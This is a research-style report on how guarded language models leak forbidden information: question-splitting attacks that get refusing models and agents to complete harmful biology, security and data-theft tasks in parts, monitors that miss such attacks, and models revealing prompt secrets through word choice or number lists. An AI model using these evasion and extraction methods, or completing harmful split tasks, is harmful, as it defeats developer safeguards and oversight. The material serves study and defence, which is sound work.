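- what the reply reveals about permissible answers to the forbidden question

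The hospital clerk needs to know which department a patient will visit. If every diagnosis is confidential, there are no permissible answers, so the third quantity is zero. The second quantity is small because a diagnosis usually determines the department. An assistant with a low leakage limit could therefore tell the clerk very little about the department. It could still give the time of the appointment, which is almost unrelated to the diagnosis.

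### Can anyone find the worst case?

To set *t*, a developer has to know *L*. The owner of a salary database can work out a similar quantity, because no one person's record can change a total by more than the highest possible salary. But the developer of a language model has no list of every question a user might ask or every reply the model might give.

With only 1,000 candidate questions, there are about 1.4 quadrillion ways to choose six. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the number of combinations makes the worst case difficult to find. Their theorem lets a developer test questions one at a time, but *d* still depends on which questions a user combines.

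The worst case also depends on what the adversary already believes. If an adversary becomes certain of an answer it had given a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, the IIL is 6.9, compared with 13.8 if it had started at one in a million. The IIL has no upper limit, so the developer has to decide which starting beliefs to cover.

According to *PAC Privacy and Black Box Privatization*, a bound that holds for every possible belief requires outputs that look nearly the same whatever the sensitive data is. A model that answers questions about the Weasley family can't meet this standard, because its answers would have to be much the same whether or not Ron and Ginny were siblings.

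Experiments can't determine *L* either, because the leakage an attack achieves is only a lower bound on what is possible. Suppose the best known attack leaks 1.0 and a better one would leak 3.0. A developer who sets *L* to 1.0 and lets the model answer 10% of the time would expect a leakage of 0.1, but the better attack would get 0.3. All three of Kaneko and Baldwin's statistical methods also estimate lower bounds. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) does the same, with an adversary that sees only the text of the replies.

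A leakage budget is more practical when the secret is well defined. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a system in which a language model in the cloud helps answer questions about private documents without receiving them. A ledger tracks how much information each answer reveals, measured in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. To test the system, the researchers hid a code with a million possible values in the documents, which is worth ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. Without a budget, the system revealed the code in 46 of 48 attempts. With a budget of 4 or 16 nats, the main version of the system never revealed it.

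The 4-nat budget gave a weak guarantee, with a formal bound on disclosure of 0.34. At 16 nats, no leaks occurred in 48 attempts, but the budget guaranteed nothing because it was larger than the information in the code. When the researchers set no limit, the median answer used 10 nats and two-thirds used 16 or fewer, so the 16-nat budget left most answers unchanged.

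## How large is the gap for refusals in biology and computer security?

In their experiments, Glukhov and colleagues used a filter to decide which WMDP questions were forbidden. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may not refuse the same questions. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both answered more than 99.9% of the WMDP questions.

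To measure the gap for trained refusal, Brown and colleagues needed questions that refusal-trained models actually refuse, so they built a benchmark called BSD (Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses). They first posted it in June 2025 and later extended it to newer models. It tests guarded models that users can reach only through a company's interface, and it does not involve unlearning.

### Choosing questions that can show a gap

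If a guarded model answers a question when someone asks it directly, nobody needs to split the question. On WMDP's biology questions, Brown and colleagues even got fewer right answers by splitting the questions than by asking them directly.

The questions also have to be too hard for a weak model that anyone can download and run without safeguards. Otherwise the adversary could use that model instead of the guarded one. HarmBench, a common set of harmful requests, is too easy because the small open model Qwen2.5-7B can complete more than 90% of it.

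Finally, a capable model without safeguards must be able to answer the questions. If it can't, a low score for the guarded model may mean only that the questions are too difficult or have no clear answer.

These conditions let researchers measure misuse uplift, which is what an adversary achieves with a guarded model beyond what a weaker, unguarded model already gives. On a set of questions,

misuse uplift = score with the guarded model's help − score without it.

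IIL measures how far an adversary's belief moves, whereas misuse uplift counts how many more questions the adversary gets right.

### From 4,800 candidates to 50

Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP biology questions into harder and more dangerous ones on the same topics. They then applied three filters, keeping a question only if:

- several capable models that were willing to answer it all chose the same option
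- Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused it
- two weaker open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, got it wrong in at least four of five runs.

According to the main text, 50 of 4,800 candidates survived, or about 1%. The appendix describes three rounds of 3,000, 2,000 and 2,500 candidates, 7,500 in total. These rounds produced 15, 26 and 16 questions, and the researchers dropped the 7 that were most like the others, leaving 50. With 7,500 candidates, the survival rate was 0.7%.

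The rate is low because the conditions are rarely all met at once. Brown and colleagues also started from difficult mathematics problems and standard jailbreak requests, but no questions passed.

### Direct questions and split questions

The adversary in the main experiment was Qwen2.5-7B. It split questions much as the adversaries of Glukhov and colleagues did, and made up to twelve calls to the guarded model per question. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with the researchers' own version of question splitting.

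| Guarded model | Direct query | Question splitting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 50.6 | 49.3 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 81.2 | 3.5 |

A test with only direct questions would make GPT-5 look almost perfectly safe. Splitting the questions produced the right answer about half the time.

The gap is widest for the two models that refuse most firmly, partly because a score of 1.3% has far more room to rise than a score of 77.7%, and partly because a model that refuses a whole question may still answer its parts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0% of the smaller questions, and GPT-5 answered 48.3%. At those rates, a model would answer five or six of twelve smaller questions on a subject where it almost never answers the full question. With o3-mini, the adversary could usually get the answer by asking directly, so splitting the question added little.

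Both of the stricter models still refused more than half of the smaller questions, so the adversary could use only the answers to the rest.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores low on direct questions because the benchmark includes only questions that this model refused. GPT-5 came out after Brown and colleagues first posted the benchmark, so its score of 1.3% is better evidence that models also refuse questions chosen using a different model.

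The first version of the paper compares question splitting with four jailbreaks on six guarded models, none of them GPT-5. Splitting had the highest score on only two, GPT-4o and o3. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best jailbreak scored 46.7%, almost the same as splitting. Splitting's main advantage is that it is harder to detect.

### How much of the rise is leakage?

The comparison in the table exaggerates how much the guarded models revealed. BSD's questions are multiple choice, so guessing scores about 25%, while a refusal scores zero. In question splitting, a small model that never refuses makes the final choice, so the score would rise well above 1.3% even if GPT-5 refused every smaller question.

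Write *D* for the score on direct questions, *S* for the score with question splitting, and *W* for the score of the weak model working alone. The gap then has two parts:

*S* − *D* = (*S* − *W*) + (*W* − *D*).

The first part is misuse uplift. The second part comes from replacing a model that refuses with one that will guess, and it contains no information from the guarded model.

Brown and colleagues measured *W* by having small models write the smaller questions, answer them and make the final choice. The scores ranged from 27.6% to 33.2%, depending on how many smaller questions there were and which small model wrote them. With twelve questions from the model they had trained for the purpose, the score was 30.0%. Using that figure for *W* gives these results, in percentage points:

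| Guarded model | Gap (*S* − *D*) | Misuse uplift (*S* − *W*) | Effect of guessing (*W* − *D*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.0 | 16.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5 | 49.3 | 20.6 | 28.7 |
| o3-mini | 3.5 | 51.2 | −47.7 |

More than half of the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is therefore unrelated to leakage. The gap is still substantial when leakage is excluded, with the adversary answering about 51% of the questions with GPT-5's help instead of 30%.

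The models also rank differently by gap than by misuse uplift, which measures how much the guardrail lets through. o3-mini has the smallest gap but by far the largest misuse uplift, because it answers most of the questions even when they are asked directly. The gap measures only how much a direct test overstates the guardrail's effectiveness, so a developer could make it small by removing the guardrail.

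Subtracting *W* also removes what the adversary gained from its own reasoning, which IIL does not separate out. The weak model went through the same steps without help, so the remaining rise should come from the guarded model's answers. A separate test with GPT-4.1 supports this. The score rose steadily with the number of smaller questions when GPT-4.1 answered them, but extra questions made no difference when the weak model answered them itself.

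### How much weight can 50 questions bear?

With 50 questions, a score of 46% has a standard error of about 7 points. If the scores with and without help were independent, the uplift of 16.0 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have a standard error of nearly 10. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because Brown and colleagues used the same questions for both scores and repeated the attacks. Even so, the data are too imprecise to distinguish an uplift of 16 points from one of 20.

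The answer key is another weakness. It treats an answer as correct if several capable models gave it, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. The difficulty filter makes this worse. If the key is wrong and a weak model picks the correct option, the filter counts that as a failure and is more likely to keep the question. Some of the measured uplift could then come from GPT-5 giving the weak model the same wrong answer as the key.

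The answer key is unlikely to be wrong often, though. Brown and colleagues compared ten models' scores on BSD with a measure of their general ability in biology, and the rankings matched closely, with a correlation of 0.94. For WMDP's biology questions, the correlation was only 0.11.

They used the same process to write 15 cybersecurity questions. Splitting raised scores there too, but by less than in biology. Each question is worth almost 7 points, so this is weak evidence about computer security.

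The choice of weak model matters more than any of this. The researchers selected the questions because Qwen2.5-7B failed them, so its low score is also partly a result of that selection. In the revised version, they used four much larger open models as the adversary. Qwen2.5-72B answered 68% of the questions on its own and 78% with help from GPT-5. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both with and without GPT-5. Gemini 2.5, another guarded model, helped more, adding 20 points to Qwen2.5-72B's score and 12 to Qwen3-235B's.

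Llama-3.1-405B gained the most, 37 points with help from GPT-5 and 47 with help from Gemini 2.5. But it scored only 34% alone, partly because it refused some of the questions, so the scoring problem also affects the adversary's baseline.

GPT-5's uplift of 20.6 points therefore applies to an adversary with a very small model. Anyone who could run Qwen3-235B in 2025 had little reason to use GPT-5 for these questions. As open models improve, misuse uplift on a fixed set of questions falls even if the guardrail stays the same, so the developer has to keep replacing the questions.

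### Results for models from 2026

All the guarded models in BSD are out of date. Tests of newer ones mostly have an AI agent take actions on a computer, such as editing files or querying a database.

The largest is DecompBench, which Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) introduce in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. It has 253 harmful tasks in a simulated company, including data theft and tampering with records. The researchers gave each task to seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, first as a single request and then as about six smaller ones, clearing the conversation after each.

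Six of the seven agents refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the tasks when given them whole. When the researchers split each task into smaller requests, the same agents refused only 5.5% to 16.6% of the tasks, even though declining any one request counted as refusing the task. The share of tasks they completed rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%.

Guessing explains very little of this rise. A task counts as complete only if it passes all its checks, and about three-quarters of the checks test for a specific change in the simulated company's systems. As a control, Kothamasu and colleagues used a small Llama model with its refusals removed, which completed no tasks even though it refused none.

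However, that control covered only the whole tasks, and small tasks are easier than large ones. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused 23.8% of the whole tasks and completed 15.7%, which is 21% of those it did not refuse. When the researchers split the tasks, it completed 32.0%, so splitting seems to have made the work easier as well as less likely to trigger a refusal.

The other six agents add between 11 and 36 points to the 32.0% baseline of Qwen3-Coder-30B, which anyone can download. This is a better estimate of misuse uplift than a comparison with the Llama model, but it could still be too high because one of the six, GLM-5.3, is also open. An adversary could try to remove its refusals, and if that worked, GLM-5.3 would be the better baseline.

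Splitting does not help against every model. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two harmful tasks that an expert had divided into parts. The average success rate was 18.7% with all the parts in one prompt, 26% with the parts spread over one conversation, and 37.4% with a separate session for each part. The rate did not rise meaningfully for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success meant achieving at least half of the items on a scoring list, a lower bar than in DecompBench.

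*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to BSD, measured uplift on hard security exercises in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text, so guessing does not help. The open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of the exercises alone, but it solved between 36.7% and 40.0% when it directed copies of GPT-5.2 that each saw only a small part of the task. The two runs also used different software to organise the work, which may account for some of the rise. The researchers treated the exercises as forbidden to test monitors, so the result measures uplift, not the gap between refused and split requests.

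In biology, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and agent software. They refused many routine research tasks and missed many concealed threats, because refusals depended more on a request's wording than on the underlying biology. A guardrail with this weakness would probably also let through a harmful request split into smaller questions with no alarming words, though the benchmark did not test that. According to *BioTIER* (2026), some models freely give out high-risk biological information while others refuse harmless content. If a capable, permissive model is available, an adversary gains nothing by splitting questions to get them past a stricter one.

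### Monitoring one request at a time

A developer who can't get the model to refuse harmless-looking parts may hope to detect them with a monitor, a separate system that watches for misuse. In their 2025 experiments, Brown and colleagues first tried Llama Guard 3, which judged each request separately. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen harmful request as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

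Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on split questions. After extra training on examples of each attack, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

These scores depend on an unusual definition of harm. A smaller question counted as harmful if it came from a BSD question and harmless if it came from a WMDP question. Many of the "harmful" ones may be ordinary, in which case letting them through is correct.

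Monitors have improved a great deal since Llama Guard 3. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity. It caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in records of agents' work, with a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless records. A monitor that used only the text caught 72.7%. But the researchers had labelled these passages as harmful, and a better detector of harmful passages can still miss an attack whose parts are all harmless.

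### Monitoring a user's requests together

Brown and colleagues therefore tested a monitor that stores each user's most suspicious requests and shows them to a language model along with the new one. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, this raised the AUC for split questions from 0.71 to 0.86. With the retrained Llama Guard 3, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the method depends on a judge that can reason about several requests at once.

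The record helps most when harmful requests are rare. Each monitor had to catch 90% of the harmful cases. When 1 request in 10 was harmful, 15.6% of alarms were correct for the monitor that judged single requests, compared with 18.7% for the one with a record. When 1 in 1,000 was harmful, the figures were 0.3% and 13.9%.

More than 80% of even the better monitor's alarms were false. The paper calls this the false-positive rate, a term that normally means the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags. A company could use these alarms to choose accounts for human review, but blocking every flagged user would mostly punish innocent people. The record also works only if the harmful requests look a little more suspicious than the user's ordinary ones, because the monitor drops the rest from it.

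Isak and Dressman's system, Magnet, uses a list of the parts of a known harmful goal and records which ones a user has already obtained. It flags the user once they have enough of them, so it doesn't rely on suspicion. For the path through Arthur Weasley, the list would have two entries, one for each child. A user who learned one on Monday and the other on Friday would complete it, however many questions about Quidditch came in between. But an expert has to write every list in advance, so Magnet can't detect a path nobody has thought of.

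A monitor also has to raise the alarm in time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on records of agents carrying out split tasks and other attacks. Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished harmful records of split tasks from harmless ones well, with an AUC of 0.95. But every monitor did poorly on split tasks when an alarm counted only if it came after the agent's first harmful step and no later than the completion of the goal. Timing matters at least as much for a protected fact, because a service can't take back an answer the user has read.

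### Users with more than one account

Keeping a record for each user helps little if one person spreads the questions over several accounts. In the 2026 follow-up, Brown and colleagues found that on security exercises, a standard monitor caught such attacks only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. They built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and has a language model judge the suspicious groups.

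With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of the attacks and flagged between 2.35% and 3.09% of the harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75.0% and flagged 2.72%. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and the standard one caught 55%, and both flagged 1.47% of the harmless ones.

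Against this larger background, the new monitor could still catch 85.0% of the attacks, but only by flagging 4.30% of the harmless conversations. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, it would interrupt 43,000 of them. The standard monitor would have to interrupt about 90,000 to catch as many attacks.

Grouping works only if the parts of an attack resemble one another, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can disguise them. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, conclude that a service that cannot reliably tell which requests come from the same person cannot reliably stop question splitting without also turning away many legitimate users.

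## Does telling a model to keep a secret stop others from inferring it?

Experiments from 2026 show that a model can refuse every request for a secret in its prompt and still give it away, because the secret can change how the model writes. Even a random passcode in a system prompt may therefore not be safe, although question splitting can't reveal it because no other fact gives a clue to it.

The guardrail in these experiments was an instruction in the prompt. The main ones involved no unlearning and no filters.

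### One word and two stories

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models one of 15 secret words, such as "violin", "patience" or "invoice", told them not to mention or hint at it, and then asked for a short story. No story contained its secret word, but when the word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a woman who finds "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant" and plays it with a bow.

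A guesser model saw two stories written with different secret words. It was given one of the words and had to pick the story written with it, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. By default, the guesser was the same model as the writer.

The guesser was right 79% of the time for Llama 4 Maverick, 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, 70.5% for Sonnet 4.6 and 64% for Grok 4. It did slightly worse than chance for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 42% and 45%. Holtzman and West count these two as leaking in reverse, but the evidence for that is weak. The significance tests assume that the trials are independent, but each model's 420 trials reuse the same 15 stories in different pairs.

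The higher scores are more convincing. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their words 87% of the time, better than DeepSeek itself did, so the text contains clues that a different model can recognise. The four models that had leaked most still scored between 60% and 70% when the words were 15 nouns drawn at random from a frequency list.

### What 79% means in bits

A guesser choosing between two equally likely answers is missing one bit of information. If it is right with probability *p*, and is equally likely to be wrong in either direction, it has gained

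1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

For *p* = 0.79, this is 1 − 0.269 − 0.473, or about 0.26 bits. (If the errors are lopsided, the same accuracy means a gain of at least this much.)

In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) prefer to measure leakage by how much easier guessing becomes. Here the chance of a correct guess rises from 0.5 to 0.79, a factor of 1.58, so the leakage is log₂ 1.58, or 0.66 bits. This measure suits cases where one correct guess is enough to cause harm. By either measure, a choice between two answers can reveal at most one bit.

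A gain of 0.26 bits is real leakage, because a story that the secret had not influenced would give zero. The leakage can also build up across stories. If a guesser could read five stories about the same secret and its errors were independent, a majority vote of its five guesses would be right about 93% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, though, since some words leak much more reliably than others.

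An average of 0.26 bits is still far from disclosure. Picking out one of 15 equally likely words takes 3.9 bits, and a real user would rarely have such a short list. But some stories revealed far more than the average. After seeing a single story, the guesser named the word within 20 attempts in 45 of 210 trials across the seven models, including 14 of 30 for Opus.

### Stronger instructions

The instruction not to reveal the word helped most models conceal it. Without the instruction, the guesser was right 97% to 100% of the time for Llama, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4, a gain of at least 0.8 bits. For Opus, the guesser was right 78% of the time with or without it.

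Holtzman and West then told the models to avoid any themes, imagery or word choices associated with the secret. The guesser named the exact word in only 2 of 210 trials. But in the two-story test it usually picked the wrong story, because the models had avoided anything related to the secret. When the secret was "patience", for example, Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over 90 miles an hour.

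Anyone who knows about the instruction can reverse the guess, so a guesser who is wrong 79% of the time is as informative as one who is right 79% of the time. The table applies the formula above to both instructions.

| Model | Told not to reveal: correct | Gain (bits) | Told to avoid associations: correct | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 0.26 | 26.7% | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 0.24 | 25.0% | 0.19 |
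| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 0.23 | 47.5% | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 0.12 | 26.0% | 0.17 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 0.06 | 30.3% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 0.01 | 21.0% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 0.02 | 8.8% | 0.57 |

For four of the seven models, the stronger instruction gave an informed guesser more information. GPT-5.4 went from giving almost no information to having the highest figure in the table. Only DeepSeek's stories became neutral.

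Sonnet's choice of setting also gave away a secret. When told to avoid associations, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, with various secrets, but it set the story whose secret was "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room.

### Model size and kinds of writing

Larger models showed more leakage. In the Llama family, models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. Google's Gemma 3 scored 59% with 4 billion weights and 83% to 84% with 12 billion and 27 billion. Since each model also did its own guessing, the small models' lower scores may reflect poor guessing rather than less leakage.

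Research on a related effect suggests this isn't the whole explanation. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, showed that irrelevant details in a prompt influence what a model writes, even when nothing is secret. They called this semantic leakage. According to *Guilt by Association* (2026), it happens even when the detail is about a different person than the one in the question. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, measured it in models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, using meaning-comparison software instead of a guesser. The smallest model generally leaked least, partly because it often wrote the same continuation whatever the prompt said, but the largest did not always leak most.

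Similar replies also explain why short jokes leaked nothing. Opus told the same joke about atoms making up everything for 11 of the 15 secrets, and a reply that doesn't change with the secret can't reveal it. Longer jokes did leak for some models, scoring 72% for Sonnet and 70% for DeepSeek. Five-paragraph essays leaked clearly only for Llama (71%), perhaps because their fixed structure left the models fewer choices.

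### Numbers recovered after a refusal

Fairoze and colleagues tested secrets that were more like passcodes. They gave eight commercial models a random number to keep confidential, then asked for it directly 160 times. The models refused every time.

The researchers also sent the models harmless requests, such as asking for a list of random numbers, and trained a small model to predict the secret from the replies. For two-digit secrets, it recovered every test number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A random two-digit number contains log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. After the replies, 2.06 bits of uncertainty remained for Opus and 0.54 for Gemini, compared with 6.62 for GPT-5.4 nano, which revealed almost nothing. (Uncertainty can remain even when every top guess is right, because the predictor isn't fully confident in its guesses.)

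The predictor recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus and 44% from Gemini. The Opus result came from adapting later requests to earlier guesses. With fixed requests, the predictor recovered 44% from Opus as well. These are all best-case results because the researchers reported whichever requests and prediction methods worked best for each model.

Leakage again depended on the kind of request. Lists and tables of numbers leaked most, while creative writing and conversation revealed nothing detectable about two-digit secrets. But in a separate test with a one-digit secret and real users' requests, a predictor identified the digit from Opus's replies 61% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, even after the researchers had removed every digit from the text. That test had only 80 cases, but the same predictors did no better than chance when the researchers trained them on shuffled secrets.

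The most worrying result for personal records is that a trained predictor did better than chance at telling from Opus's ordinary replies whether a particular stored memory about a user, such as a health condition, had been in the prompt. Its rate of correct detections exceeded its rate of false alarms by 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a language model that looked for the memory in the text. The test covered only one invented user, and detecting whether a particular memory was present is easier than discovering an unknown one.

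An attacker who actively steers the model, instead of only reading ordinary replies, can extract much longer secrets.

### Clues in what the model avoids

Fairoze and colleagues think these leaks come from avoidance. A model asked for random numbers tends to leave out the one it is protecting, much as Sonnet left out its usual lighthouse. When the researchers put several numbers in the prompt and told the model to protect one, the predictor could recover only that one. Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret more also leaked more, but this mostly reflects the difference between models that leaked and models that hardly did.

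If avoidance is the cause, a more forceful instruction could make the secret easier to infer. With a long confidentiality policy, the predictor got 64% of Opus's digits right, compared with 5% when the prompt only asked the model to keep the number private. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, while Gemini leaked heavily with either wording. However, the researchers had trained the predictor on a third wording and did not retrain it, so the 5% may partly reflect an unfamiliar prompt. A casual instruction might also do less to prevent direct disclosure.

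A smaller model responded differently. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN in the prompt of Qwen3-8B and asked for random numbers. 79.2% of the time, an observer with access to the model's weights could identify which of five prompts the model had been given, compared with 20% by chance. Warning the model that its output would be audited cut this to 44.0% but did not end the leakage. The effect of stricter wording therefore depends on the model, and perhaps on what the wording asks for.

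This route is different from inference through related facts. Ron's parents are evidence about his sister because of how families work, whichever model states who they are, whereas a list of random numbers is evidence about a PIN only because of how a particular model behaves with that PIN in its prompt. The PIN's supporting subgraph would be empty, so it would get a perfect protection score on a measure based on related facts. Even for "violin", where the story's theme is the clue, the story need not state any fact that implies the word.

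Filters that scan replies for a secret can also miss clues that let others infer it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that scanning replies for the secret was the only defence that never failed, but it counted only disclosure. A scan for the secret word would have let through every one of Holtzman and West's stories. Bhardwaj and colleagues discarded every list that contained the PIN or a close variant of it. From about 20 of the remaining lists, they still recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly, though each PIN had 10,000 possible values.

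These results may not carry over to facts that a model learned in training and refuses to state. Such a fact is one of millions in the weights, and usually nothing in the prompt singles it out. A system prompt that names the forbidden fact might create the same problem, but these experiments did not test that.

### Remedies

Holtzman and West gave each model a decoy, a second word to focus on instead of the secret. For Llama, the score for the real secret fell to 51% and the decoy leaked at 71%. DeepSeek and Opus improved by 16 to 19 points, but the decoy did not draw Sonnet's writing away from the secret. Nobody has tested this with realistic secrets.

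Bhardwaj and colleagues added random noise to the model's choice of numbers. The number of PINs recovered fell from four of six to one, and to none with more noise. They say this doesn't establish that the remedy works, because six PINs are very few and the noisy runs used a less precise version of the model.

The most thoroughly tested remedy is to replace replies that the secret prompt seems to have influenced. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) uses a reply's probability to judge whether this has happened and, if so, generates a new reply from a harmless dummy prompt. Refusing would give users another clue, because they could try out guesses and see which ones triggered a refusal.

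The PromptKeeper tests measured how closely attackers could reconstruct the system prompt, using a similarity score with a maximum of 100. With direct attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, PromptKeeper reduced the score from 91.0 to 73.1, about the same as when the model had no secret prompt (73.2). With ordinary questions, the score fell from 90.9 to 85.0, compared with 83.0 for no secret prompt. Adding an instruction not to reveal the prompt barely helped in either case. The tests used only two small models and measured the reconstruction of whole prompts, so they don't show whether PromptKeeper would stop a predictor trained to find one number.

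Fairoze and colleagues suggest training models so that their replies are nearly the same whatever the secret is. If the secret is a short number, a developer could train the model to produce it as often as any other value. They have not tested this, and they don't know how to do it for secrets in ordinary language, where nobody can list the alternatives.

Holtzman and West cite a proof in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) as a theoretical basis for their findings. The proof concerns a model that has to invent a secret and remember it using only the visible conversation. The models in their study had the secret in a hidden prompt, so the proof does not show that leakage is inevitable for them.

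Bhardwaj and colleagues and the PromptKeeper paper both point out that the only certain remedy is never to give the secret to the model that writes the reply. For example, a separate program can check a password without the model ever seeing it. But a hospital assistant that answers a clerk's questions from a patient's record must have that record, although the developer can leave out any part the task doesn't require.

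## What does it cost to withhold the supporting facts as well?

Leaving a diagnosis out of the hospital assistant's record won't hide it if the clerk can guess it from the department. Withholding supporting facts such as the department would make the diagnosis harder to guess, but people also need those facts for ordinary reasons.

Researchers have measured the drawbacks of withholding supporting facts most directly for unlearning. For refusals, the closest evidence comes from guardrails that block much more than the content their developers worry about.

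### Finding the cheapest cut

Wang and colleagues try to keep the loss small by removing only enough supporting facts to break every path to the target. To find these paths, a program starts from the target's subject, asks the model for related facts, collects the names in the replies and checks how each one is related to the entity before it. It repeats this until a path reaches the target's object or becomes too long. Because a reply includes only part of the information stored in the model, the researchers also read names from the model's internal activity with a technique called the Jacobian lens. This increased the number of usable paths by 18% for Qwen3.5-27B and 66% for Gemma4-31B.

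A path can connect two people without supporting the target. For example, Ron is friends with Harry, who marries Ginny, but this doesn't imply that Ron is Ginny's brother. A judge model therefore discards such paths, and a second check discards paths containing facts that the model doesn't confidently hold.

Each remaining fact gets a weight equal to the model's confidence in it. The program then finds the minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every path. Take the two paths that show Ron and Ginny to be siblings, and suppose the model has these confidences:

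- (Arthur, father of, Ron): 0.95
- (Arthur, father of, Ginny): 0.60
- (Molly, mother of, Ron): 0.90
- (Molly, mother of, Ginny): 0.80

Breaking both paths takes one fact about Arthur and one about Molly, so there are four ways to do it with two facts.

| Facts removed | Total weight |
|---|---|
| Ron's father and Ron's mother | 1.85 |
| Ron's father and Ginny's mother | 1.75 |
| Ginny's father and Ron's mother | 1.50 |
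| Ginny's father and Ginny's mother | 1.40 |

The last row is the minimum cut. Any of the four pairs, together with the target, would be a minimal deep unlearning set as Wu and colleagues define it, and the weights determine which one to use.

In this example, the minimum cut is the least certain fact on each path. Choosing facts this way can fail to give the minimum cut when paths share a fact. Suppose the model can't identify Ginny's mother but has a confidence of 0.50 that Molly's husband is Arthur. The second path now runs from Ron to his mother Molly, to her husband Arthur, and to his daughter Ginny. Taking the least certain fact from each path would remove the facts identifying Ginny's father and Molly's husband, for a total of 1.10. Removing only the fact identifying Ginny's father breaks both paths, for a total of 0.60.

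Under these weights, losing a fact counts for more if the model is sure of it, but that may not match what users need. After the cut in the table, the model can name Ron's parents but not Ginny's, which doesn't help a user who wants to know about Ginny.

### A different score with the same name

Wang and colleagues' Unlearning Effectiveness Score (UES) differs from the one Wei and colleagues used in 2025, which relies on a judge's rating of all the remaining evidence together. The newer UES scores each supporting path separately. A path scores 1 if the model now gets any of its facts wrong, answers "Unknown", or has no confidence in the right answer. Otherwise, the score is the relative fall in the path's confidence, where a path's confidence is that of its least certain fact. The UES averages these scores over the paths for each target and then over the targets.

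Suppose that after unlearning, the model can no longer name Arthur as Ginny's father, and its confidence that Molly is her mother has fallen from 0.80 to 0.60. The path through Arthur scores 1 and the path through Molly scores (0.80 − 0.60)/0.80 = 0.25, so the UES for this target is 0.625. Yet the model still names Molly as the mother of both children, and a user needs only that path to infer the target. The newer score also leaves out the target itself, so it doesn't measure whether the model still states that fact directly.

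### Results on two recent models

The researchers chose 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels as targets for each model. Adding the minimum cuts brought the number of facts to forget to 236 for Qwen and 232 for Gemma. Adding every supporting fact the search had found brought it to 616 for Qwen and 639 for Gemma.

The table shows the results for one of the five unlearning methods tested, a version of NPO that also trains the model on a retain set. The last column gives the share of questions about other nearby facts that the model answered as it had before unlearning.

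| Model | Facts to forget | UES | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and minimum cuts | 0.883 | 0.891 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and minimum cuts | 0.583 | 0.844 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 |

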